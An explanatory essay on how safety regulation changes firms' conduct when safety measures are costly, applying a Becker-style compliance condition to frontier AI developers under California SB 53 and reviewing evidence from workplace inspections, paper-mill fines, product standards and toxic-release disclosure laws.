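# How regulation changes developer conduct when safety measures add cost to development

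## Why developers may leave out costly safety measures, and what a legal duty can change

Safety regulation uses law to make companies find or reduce the harm that their products and operations cause. Governments have long applied it to factories, chemical plants, cars and food, and in the 2020s they began to apply it to artificial intelligence. Its effect is most doubtful when safety measures are costly, because companies then have a reason to delay them or do the minimum.

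The AI companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

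### The developer's choice

A safety measure is anything a developer does to find or reduce harm from its product, such as testing it, adding a safeguard, improving security or delaying release. The developer pays for these measures, but most of the benefit goes to other people. If a measure stops a stranger from using the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits but pays the developer nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an ordinary market failure, and adds that companies have even less reason to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

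A developer can recover some of the benefit by charging more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay for safety. But the supplier negotiates its fee with each agency separately and keeps only part of the gain, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies generally invest more than the profit-maximising amount because they compete with one another, so competition does not always erode safety. The paper leaves out the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses, and the victims of a catastrophe are mostly not customers who can negotiate a fee.

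According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), underinvestment in safety research is likely because, as with basic research, the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others.

The safety cost of a measure is any money, staff, computing power, time, performance or sales the developer gives up for it. Delay may be the largest part, although the developer receives no bill for it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned investors in its October 2026 listing documents that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company.

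A developer that wants to pay for safety measures may still be unable to. Funding for safety is unreliable when it comes from a discretionary budget, a grant or future income that may not arrive. A testing team that depends on next year's revenue can lose half its staff mid-project, even if everyone at the company thought the project worthwhile when it began.

### When compliance pays

A legal duty adds a penalty to the choice. Write C for the safety cost and B for the private benefit, which is what the developer itself gains from the measure, for instance through more trusting customers. Write p for the chance that an authority finds and punishes a breach, and F for the penalty. Complying leaves the developer with B − C. Breaching the duty leaves it, on average, with −pF. A developer that cares only about profit therefore complies when

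C ≤ B + pF.

The reasoning derives from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and punishment* (1968), he treated both the likelihood and the size of punishment as things the public chooses. The public sets the likelihood partly through its spending on police and courts.

Suppose a safety measure costs the developer C = 10 and brings it a benefit of B = 4, in any unit of money. With no law, the developer skips it, even if it would spare other people harm worth 50. Now suppose a law requires the measure, and a developer that skips it has a probability p = 0.2 of paying a penalty F = 20. The expected penalty is pF = 4, so complying is worth B + pF = 8 to the developer, which is still less than the measure costs. If the regulator hires more inspectors and p rises to 0.4, that total rises to 12 and the developer gains by complying. Doubling the penalty to 40 while p stays at 0.2 would have the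 same effect in this calculation without the expense of more inspectors, at least until the penalty exceeds what the company owns. Real firms may not calculate this way, and only evidence from actual inspections and fines can show how closely their conduct fits the calculation.

Unreliable funding can raise C. In a lean year, the company may need the same 10 to keep a training run going, which could make it worth 14 to the company. C is then 14, so even a right side of 12 is too small. The duty still has some effect, because a manager who cuts the safety budget must weigh an expected penalty against the saving, but it does not provide the money for the safety measures.

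The cost of compliance also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that 3 of the 10 are sales lost to competitors who skip the measure. If a rule binds every developer and the rivals comply, that loss disappears, C falls to 7, and the developer complies at the original p of 0.2, because 7 is less than 8. If the rivals all breach the rule, C stays at 10 and breaching is more profitable. Weak enforcement of a common rule therefore leaves two stable outcomes, in which either everyone complies or no one does. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the others to do. A promise among the companies would not be enough, because even if every rival kept it, the measure would cost 7 and return 4.

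Developers describe their situation in similar terms. By July 2026, AI leaders were converging on the view that a slowdown might become necessary but that no laboratory could afford to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gives a "collective action problem" as its reason for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its frontier framework (a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks). The earlier version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Such statements also give a company an excuse not to act alone, so they are weak evidence of how much it would lose in sales by doing so.

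*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare developers acting alone with developers under a common rule. In the model, each developer gains a commercial prize by arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on the share of computing power used for capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. If only one developer holds back, its rivals slow down less than they would under the rule, and the probability of catastrophe falls by less.

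Gan assumed the 75 per cent figure, taking it from another group's scenario, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. A comparison within the model is more informative. Forcing every developer to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety research lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent, because each developer still gains by going faster. A rule that binds all rivals removes the competitive penalty only for the conduct it covers.

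### What a law can require

An assessment duty requires an organisation to study possible harms, but not to reduce them. For example, a US federal agency that plans a highway must first examine the environmental effects, but may then build the road regardless. A mitigation duty requires an organisation to reduce a harm or keep it below a set level, as when a city makes shopkeepers clear ice from the pavement. A disclosure duty requires an organisation to publish information or report it to an authority, as when restaurants must put calorie counts on their menus.

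For assessment and disclosure duties, the C in the condition is only the cost of the study or report, so a developer can comply fully without reducing the harm. Conduct changes only if managers learn something or outsiders react, which raises B. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) recount that some managers were shocked to find their company at or near the top of the list of polluters after Congress required firms in 1986 to report their releases of toxic substances. Their firms then began setting goals and monitoring releases.

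Lawmakers have usually written mitigation duties as either technology standards or performance standards. A technology standard requires a specific measure, such as seat belts in cars. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on exhaust emissions, and lets the carmaker choose how to meet it. Both require the regulator to know a good deal, either about which device works or about what level is safe and how to measure it.

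Management-based regulation shifts much of that burden to the firm, which must write and follow its own plan for controlling risk. A food factory, for example, works out where bacteria could enter its process and sets its own checks at those points. Congress applied this approach to large chemical facilities in 1990, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and US plants had come close to disaster more than a dozen times in a decade. Managers must list their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a prevention plan. Coglianese and Nash think the approach works well when dangers vary from site to site and managers understand them better than officials do.

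How much such a rule constrains firms depends on how it is drafted. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but it does not require them to carry the plan out, so in practice it is close to an assessment duty. By contrast, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, although they write the contents themselves.

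Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it doesn't require an official to write a specific rule. For example, a shop pays damages to a customer who slips on its wet floor, even if no rule covers floor cleaning. Damages take the place of F, and the chance that a victim sues and wins takes the place of p. That chance may be low for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

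In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what firms would choose anyway does not change their spending, while a very strict one can drive the supplier out of the market or lead customers to give up on its model. Both results assume perfect enforcement.

### How to tell whether the law made the difference

Firms sometimes do what a law requires for reasons of their own, so a fall in harm after a law does not show that the law caused it. Showing that requires an estimate of what would have happened without the law. US air pollution is the classic example. Concentrations of sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, fell by about 80 per cent in the three decades after the Clean Air Act of 1970, but they were already falling before it. Average readings at 21 urban monitors dropped by about 40 per cent between 1962 and 1969, according to *Analyzing National Air Quality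 Trends* by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) notes that critics have faulted the government's own studies of the Act for crediting it with every improvement since 1970.

A comparison group helps estimate what would have happened without a rule. Suppose accidents fall from 100 to 60 where the rule applies, and from 100 to 70 in similar places where it does not. The rule's estimated effect is then 10 fewer accidents, not 40. This estimate is sound only if accidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule, and that assumption is often the weak point.

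*Did the Clean Air Act Cause the Remarkable Decline in Sulfur Dioxide Concentrations?* (Greenstone, 2003) makes such a comparison between US counties. Each year the federal government designates some counties as failing its air-quality standard, and polluters there face stricter rules. Between 1975 and 1992, designation was associated with modest reductions in sulphur dioxide, which Greenstone generally could not distinguish from zero. The designated counties started with dirtier air that was already improving faster, so a raw comparison would have overstated the effect of the rules; Greenstone adjusted for this statistically. Comparing counties with pollution just above and just below the limit would have isolated that effect better, but officials had designated many counties that met the standard. Of 19 designated counties that Greenstone examined for 1990, 12 had not exceeded the standard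 in the previous ten years.

Federal rules also applied in the other counties, so the study measures only what stricter status added. Greenstone states that it does not measure the Act's effect on the whole country. He also cites studies in which the same kind of designation did reduce particulates and ozone.

If a lottery decides which firms face a rule or get an inspection, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so any later gap too large for chance to explain is the effect of the rule or inspection. Aldy and colleagues call such randomized trials extremely rare in environmental policy, because legal and other restrictions stop officials from withholding protection from some people. Researchers mostly rely instead on cases where a rule happened to apply unevenly across places or dates, and accept that some bias may remain.

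The effect of a law is harder to isolate for frontier AI because there are few frontier developers, and a law such as SB 53 covers all the large ones, which leaves hardly any comparable companies outside it. The California legislature also noted in the bill that the major developers were already publishing frontier frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the law caused the company to publish it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect risk management or actual harm.

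### Five positions

Much of the disagreement about costly safety measures concerns which terms of the compliance condition a law can change. Some argue that requirements change conduct, even when the measures are expensive, provided that someone inspects firms and punishes violations. Others think duties to assess, plan and disclose are enough, because managers act on what they learn and on what the public can see. Sceptics answer that firms settle for paper compliance, meeting the written requirement without changing their conduct as lawmakers wanted, or resort to gaming, which improves the measured result without an equal reduction in the real harm. Others object that mandates can make people less safe, or can cost more than the harm they prevent. Some would let developers choose their own measures and use liability, insurance and subsidies to give them a financial reason to make their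 products safer.

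## The case that enforced requirements change conduct

The best evidence that law can make firms pay for safety comes from cases where a rule requires a specific result and someone checks for it. In Becker's model, a regulator can make up for rare inspections with heavy fines. US regulators have often inspected rarely and fined lightly, yet many firms have complied.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

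The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this puzzle in 1988. *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) breaks it into three facts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it observes. Those it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms comply a significant portion of the time.

Harrington's answer was that regulators watch past violators more closely. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and light fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and heavier fines. A firm that fails an inspection moves to the strict group and can return to the lenient one by passing a later inspection.

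Suppose a safety measure costs a firm 10 a year and brings it no private benefit. In the lenient group, an inspector comes once every four years on average, and a violator pays no fine but moves to the strict group. In the strict group, an inspector comes once every two years on average and the fine is 16, so the expected fine is 8 a year. A firm that weighed only this year's fine would never comply, because 8 is less than 10. But a firm that keeps violating stays in the strict group and pays an average of 8 a year indefinitely. Its cheapest course is to comply in the strict group until an inspector clears it, then violate in the lenient group until an inspector catches it. It then pays 10 a year for about two years and nothing for about four, which averages about 3.3 a year, and it complies a third of the time without ever being fined.

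The same firm violates the other two-thirds of the time. Harrington's scheme gets more compliance from a small enforcement budget, but not full compliance, and it works only on firms that expect to face the same regulator for years. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested it in a laboratory, moving participants between two inspection groups according to their record. The participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts, apparently because people do not calculate their best choice exactly.

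Other economists explain the puzzle differently. Heyes and Rickman suggest that the agency tolerates some violations to win more compliance elsewhere. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, assume that firms must report their own pollution, and find that under plausible conditions lower fines lead to more compliance. These explanations have conflicting implications for fines, and deciding which is right requires evidence on what firms do after an inspection or a fine, not just the fact that they comply.

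### What an inspection achieves

Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit makes inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries tend to fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress (2012),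 Levine added that the decline seemed to last at least five years.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or went out of business more often, but the confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so they could not rule out a substantial loss of sales.

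The study was not quite an experiment, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in Cal/OSHA's lottery and built the comparison group themselves by matching on industry, region and size. For that reason, a review in the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the causal evidence as "moderate", although injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

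The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 unusually hazardous ones between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the philanthropy that supported the study, selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over the year of selection and the next three. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100. The 3 per cent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected in that time and about a quarter of the others were. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented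 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. The smaller result has the advantage that the researchers committed to its method in advance.

A third design gives a higher estimate. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff, so inspectors visited workplaces just above the cutoff more often than similar ones just below it. By comparing the two groups, Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, estimate that an inspection cut the more serious injury cases by about 20 per cent. Their estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff. They also say that most earlier studies found little or no effect, and that the costs to OSHA and employers offset the gains at the cutoff.

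An inspection probably reduces injuries by a few per cent, perhaps up to a tenth. The effect is modest, but these studies measure only what a visit adds at a workplace where the law already applies. They miss deterrence, because a firm that fits machine guards for fear of an inspection looks equally safe in the inspected and uninspected groups.

### How one firm's penalty affects others

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested whether enforcement deterred pollution violations at 217 large US pulp and paper mills. The mills must report their discharges of organic waste and suspended solids every month, so violations are recorded even without an inspection. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators in 23 jurisdictions issued only 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000. After regulators fined a mill, the probability of a violation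 across all mills in that state fell by about 64 per cent in the first year and about 27 per cent in the second. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

To isolate the effect of a fine, Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's record after a fine in its state with its own record at other times, adjusting for national trends, the season and conditions in the industry. They also allowed for regulators' habit of inspecting likely violators more often. A raw comparison of violation rates gives nearly the same answer, a 62 per cent drop, so the result does not depend on these adjustments. However, it rests on a small number of fines from only eight of the 23 authorities. The fines were also not randomly timed, so a state that fined a mill may have been getting tougher in other ways at the same time.

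Mills might also respond to a fine by underreporting their pollution instead of reducing it. But Shimshack and Ward found that mills reported no more pollution when an inspector was present, and employees can go to prison for false reporting.

Violations were already fairly rare. In an average month, just over 2 per cent of the mills were in breach, so a two-thirds cut amounts to fewer than two mills in every hundred. Shimshack and Ward attribute breaches to choices about production levels, maintenance and staff attention. The fines therefore got mills to run their treatment equipment more carefully, which costs less than buying it.

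Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to other workplaces. In 2009 OSHA adopted a nationwide policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoffs. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but its penalty was more likely to be publicised. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) therefore compared how penalties just above and just below the cutoffs affected other nearby workplaces in the same sector. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, also titled *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that one press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at such workplaces within about three miles. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra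 inspections to achieve the same effect.

The difference in the underlying data is smaller than 73 per cent, which is the figure for a press release that OSHA actually issued. In the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces near a firm whose penalty exceeded the cutoff had 0.43 fewer violations than the average of 2.29, or about 19 per cent fewer, and the margin of error just includes zero. The comparison with inspections has also changed considerably since Johnson's 2017 draft, which equated a release with at least 40 inspections.

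Workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson infers that employers feared workers would use the information to demand, for example, safer conditions or higher pay. If so, publicity works mainly by raising B, the private benefit of complying, and much less through the fine. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, said that according to a former OSHA director, company lawyers reported that their clients worried more about press releases than about fines.

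This evidence does not show that penalties are generally high enough. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson, 2026) argues that law enforcement often fails to stop corporations from breaking the law and doing significant harm. That is compatible with the evidence that enforcement changes conduct, because a $48,000 fine may well change how a mill maintains its equipment but fail to deter a company that earns millions from a violation.

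### Rules that changed the product

A firm can install a guardrail or maintain a filter without changing what it sells, but two US product standards affected the design of the product itself.

Since 1994, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has required disposable cigarette lighters to be made so that at least 85 per cent of the children under five who try them in a test cannot operate them. Manufacturers choose the mechanism. In a 2002 evaluation for the commission, Smith, Greene and Singh compared lighter fires started by children under five with those started by older children, before and after the rule. The standard was aimed at the younger group, while the spread of smoke alarms or a fall in smoking would affect fires in both. Fires started by the younger children fell by 58 per cent relative to those started by the older children. If the new lighters also stopped some older children,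 the comparison understates the benefit.

Safety rules are easier to enforce for lighters than in factories. A laboratory can test a lighter's design before it goes on sale, and every lawful competitor has to meet the same test.

The figure for cars is much larger. In 2015, Charles Kahane estimated for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He started from the agency's estimates of how much each technology, from seat belts to electronic stability control, reduces the risk of death. Many of these estimates come from comparing cars built just before and just after manufacturers introduced the technology. He then used records of fatal crashes to work out how many more people would have died without it. Because he started with crashes that actually happened, his total does not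 include lives saved by better roads or less drunk driving.

The total of 613,501 lives saved does not separate the effect of the standards from the effect of the technology. It includes equipment that carmakers installed before any standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. More than half of the lives saved are due to seat belts, which work only if people wear them, and state laws played a large part in getting people to do so. The total also does not account for drivers who take more risks in safer cars. The standards themselves must have saved fewer lives than the total, and how many fewer depends on what carmakers would have installed anyway.

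### A harder test in the paper industry

Paper mills that bleach their pulp with elemental chlorine release chloroform and traces of dioxin, which is highly toxic. In 1998 the EPA issued the Cluster Rule, its first regulation to limit air and water pollution together, and predicted how far each pollutant would fall. The rule imposed strict air limits on 155 mills, 96 of which also had to meet strict water limits. To meet the water limits, mills had to change how they bleached their pulp, so the rule is a better test of costly measures than a fine for poor maintenance.

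The first results were discouraging. In a 2008 abstract in the EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, the economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian reported on 150 mills between 1996 and 2005. Toxic releases to air fell around the time the rule took effect, but releases to water did not. The reductions also did not seem larger at the mills facing stricter limits, where an effective rule should make the most difference.

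*Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015) used data from 1991 to 2009 and reached a more favourable conclusion about some pollutants. It compared changes at the regulated mills with changes at other pulp mills that the strict limits did not cover. The ranges below come from two statistical methods.

| Pollutant | Reduction the EPA predicted | Estimate for mills under both air and water limits | Estimate for mills under air limits only |
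|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% to air, 96% to water | Smaller than at mills under both limits |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17–30% | Small, indistinguishable from zero |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% | 15–52% |
| Particulates | 37% | Indistinguishable from zero | Indistinguishable from zero |

Most of the fall in chloroform came in the 1990s, before the limits took effect in about 2001. The industry's dioxin discharges also fell early, from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995, and the EPA expected the rule to remove only another 11. Some mills probably acted in anticipation of the rule, since the EPA had proposed a stricter version in 1993. Others were already under pressure from state dioxin limits, lawsuits and public opinion. Gray and Shadbegian think the rule itself may have done little more than make the slowest mills catch up.

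Another weakness of the comparison is that the mills under water limits were the ones that bleached with chlorine, so they started with far more chloroform than the rest and had more to cut. Greenstone faced a similar problem with US counties. Gray and Shadbegian repeated the analysis with more closely matched mills and got similar results, but they do not list past chloroform releases among the characteristics they used for matching.

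Even on a cautious reading, regulation of some kind probably drove much of the change, because the state limits and the expected federal rule both put legal pressure on mills. However, results under the Cluster Rule do not support the idea that a stricter limit reliably brings a proportionate cut. Mills met the target for a single chemical with a known source but fell well short on the broad category of toxic air pollutants.

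### What the successes have in common

In each successful case, firms already knew how to comply or could find out cheaply. Guardrails and seat belts existed before anyone required them, and some mills had installed cleaner pulping equipment before the final Cluster Rule appeared. The regulator also had something definite to measure, such as pounds of chloroform or the share of children who could light a lighter. Firms may try to cheat on such tests, but without them an inspector has little to enforce.

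The checks also have to continue. In Shimshack and Ward's study, the effect of a fine fell by more than half in its second year, and the effect of an inspection had largely disappeared by then. The mills they studied received about one inspection a year on top of their monthly reports. By contrast, OSHA and its state counterparts visit fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces annually, which may be one reason publicity had such a large effect there.

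Cost still limits how much enforcement changes conduct. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (2005), Gray and Shadbegian found that enforcement raised compliance overall among paper mills in the 1980s, but that mills that made their own pulp, the dirtiest part of the process, were less likely to comply and responded less to inspections. Trucking is a more extreme case. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, whose abstract appears in the same EPA collection, interviewed managers at 16 small and medium-sized trucking firms in Texas and California, which had low profits and could hardly afford cleaner vehicles. The price of new trucks influenced both the firms' response to regulation and the regulation itself, which never required owners to retire their old, dirtier trucks.

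## The case that duties to assess, plan and disclose are enough

Regulators can enforce a limit only where there is a definite result to measure, and some hazards have none. Coglianese and Nash give the example of research laboratories, whose chemical waste changes with their experiments. Supporters of duties to assess, plan and disclose expect managers in such places to reduce much of the harm without being ordered to take specific steps. California's rules on frontier frameworks partly rely on the same idea.

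### Why studying a harm might reduce it

Suppose a factory has three ways to release less solvent. New seals would cost 2 and save solvent worth 6, but nobody has measured the leak. A recovery unit would cost 5 and save 4, and a new production line would cost 50 and also save 4. A law that makes the manager trace solvent through the factory would lead the manager to install the seals, because they save more than they cost. If the factory must also publish its releases, and a cleaner record earns goodwill worth another 2 from neighbours and customers, the recovery unit becomes worthwhile too, but the new production line would still lose 44.

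Without a law, even profit-seeking companies seem to overlook savings like the seals, though the evidence is often anecdotal. Coglianese and Nash recount that a Louisiana-Pacific wood products plant found a way to recycle wood chips, which reduced waste and saved money, after it adopted an environmental management system (a company's own procedures for setting environmental goals and checking progress). But the company adopted its system after the EPA had taken it to court over unlawful air pollution, so the prosecution may have mattered more than the system.

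Larger studies of these systems conflict. Car assembly plants with a system did no better on toxic releases than those without, and British sites with one kept better records and trained more workers but had just as many accidents. In most of the studies that Coglianese and Nash review, the systems are associated with less pollution. However, some of these studies rely on managers' own reports, and companies that adopt a system voluntarily may already care more about pollution.

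A planning law may also lead a company to bring in specialists to write the plan. An employee whose job is to look for hazards may argue for measures that production managers would not have raised.

Fear of stricter rules may also motivate firms, and it helped to produce the Massachusetts planning law of 1989. Residents of Woburn had blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and a campaign group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. Industry negotiated the planning law to avoid the bans, so firms then had good reason to show that planning worked.

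### Planning laws and toxic releases

The main evidence on these laws comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created in 1986. Each year, a US factory with at least ten full-time employees must report its releases of any listed chemical that it makes or uses above a threshold amount. The list began with about 300 chemicals.

In the 1990s, 14 states also required plants to plan how they would prevent pollution and to file public progress reports. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes in releases at plants in these states with changes elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than other plants did and were much more likely to take steps to prevent pollution, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*,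 Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant that funded the study.

That is a large effect for laws that, in Massachusetts at least, left firms free to ignore their own plans. The analysis adjusted for other regulations, residents' environmental preferences in each state and differences between plants, but states chose whether to pass these laws, so some bias may remain. Because the programmes combined planning with public reporting, it is also unclear from the result which mattered more.

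Stavins and Miller expect most of the response to come from plants that can reduce pollution cheaply. Plants with high costs "will not find it in their interests to do more", even after they have written a plan. Stavins and Miller count this as an advantage because society gets the cheapest reductions first, but it is a serious drawback if only an expensive measure would prevent the harm.

Stavins and Miller report a single average effect and do not say how long it lasted. If planning works by helping plants find cheap fixes, plants should make fewer new reductions as those fixes run out, although earlier reductions may stay in place.

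Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect from a broader set of state programmes. They followed 6,486 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the programmes' effect using differences in when states acted. Annual releases fell by 11 to 15 per cent. Many programmes offered technical advice, seminars, grants or awards, while others charged plants a fee for filing reports or penalised them for not reporting. The study therefore tests pollution prevention policy in general, and only partly a duty to plan.

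The reduction came from states that acted before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, where releases fell by 28 per cent. Bui and Kapon found no significant direct effect in states that acted later. They think plants there had already learned from plants in the same industry elsewhere. If so, a simple comparison of states with and without programmes understates the benefit. The influence from other states appeared to weaken slowly over time.

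However, the early states are a weak basis for the estimate. The first programme began in 1984 but the data begin in 1988, so some states have no record of releases before their programmes started. Bui and Kapon also acknowledge that cleaner firms may have chosen to locate in greener states.

Technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional pollution rules did not already cover. This fits the idea that planning and advice uncover cheap fixes, because plants had presumably already made the easy changes where those rules applied.

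### What publication adds

Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the Toxics Release Inventory. No one had tracked these releases nationally before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the decline. Other things changed over the same period, including the rules on ordinary air pollution.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, examines why oil refineries' reported toxic releases fell. Output rose between 1987 and 1995, so lower production does not explain the fall. Refineries also had little room to switch to chemicals that were not on the reporting list, because crude oil makes up over 90 per cent of their inputs. Between 1987 and 1992, average use of three important groups of toxic inputs grew while reported releases of them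 fell. Bui concludes that the refineries did become cleaner, at a small cost. A large fall in a refinery's toxic releases relative to its capacity was associated with a productivity loss of about 1.2 per cent.

Investors do not seem to have been the reason. Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the inventory, but those studies treated each company's price change as independent, although all the figures came out on the same day. Bui instead treated the refining companies that reported to the inventory as a single portfolio and examined five trading days around each of ten announcements. Returns differed significantly from normal on four of the 50 days, when chance alone would produce two or three, and on two of those four days they were unusually high.

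State regulators had more influence. Some states added only extra reporting, advice or financial help to the federal inventory, and their refineries were no cleaner than those in states that added nothing. Other states set a numerical target for cutting toxic releases. After they did, their refineries released 10 to 14 fewer pounds a year per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries. These refineries had more to cut, since they started at 53 pounds per barrel compared with 25 to 32 elsewhere, but Bui adjusted for the starting level. She infers that disclosure probably worked by leading state officials to take stronger action.

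Those targets carried no penalties, according to Bui and Kapon, so they may have worked as a warning of stricter rules to come. The wider study of manufacturing gives this explanation little support, because total reported releases in states with targets rose by 16.5 per cent after the programmes began. Bui and Kapon suspect that clean-air rules and the small number of states distorted this result, and the increase disappeared when they left out chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act. The refinery result may not hold for other industries.

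Ordinary air-pollution rules also appear to have reduced toxic releases. Refineries in counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter rules, released about 2.6 pounds less per barrel of capacity than other refineries, compared with an average of 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants also had lower toxic air releases. Some of the reduction credited to disclosure was therefore due to the kind of regulation that disclosure was supposed to replace.

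Investors may have played a larger role in a more recent federal disclosure programme, which made power plants report their carbon dioxide emissions. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) found that plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, then cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 14 per cent, twice the reduction at all reporting plants. It suggests shareholder pressure as one reason. Large listed companies may also have found it easier to switch from coal to gas. The measure is a rate for reporting plants only, so a company could improve it by moving production to plants that do not have to report.

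Bui gives a reason why disclosure laws may differ in their effects. Buyers see a food label when they are choosing what to buy, and the information concerns their own health. A factory's toxic releases usually don't affect the people who use its products, so customers have little reason to change what they buy. Neighbours have more at stake, but Bui and Mayer had earlier found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts.

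### Why reported releases can fall when real ones do not

Factories report to the inventory only if they make or use more than the threshold amount of a chemical. Suppose a plant reports releasing 500 pounds each of chemicals A and B. The next year it reports 495 pounds of A and nothing for B, because its use of B has fallen just below the threshold. The public total drops from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if the plant still releases 500 pounds of B, the true total is 995.

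Researchers can estimate how much this matters in Massachusetts, because the state also collects figures on chemical use and invites plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why. Using these records, Stavins and Miller estimate that the thresholds could account for up to 40 per cent of the state's reported decline. That figure assumes that plants below the threshold kept releasing as much as before indefinitely, so the true share is probably smaller. The missing reports can also put a plant in the wrong quarter of the pollution ranking 45 per cent of the time, which is a serious flaw in a law that relies on outsiders to compare plants.

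Bennear's comparison uses the same inventory. Its reporting thresholds would exaggerate the effect of planning laws if those laws led more plants to drop just below them than would have done so otherwise. This could happen even if no plant was trying to avoid reporting, since the plans encourage plants to use less of a chemical.

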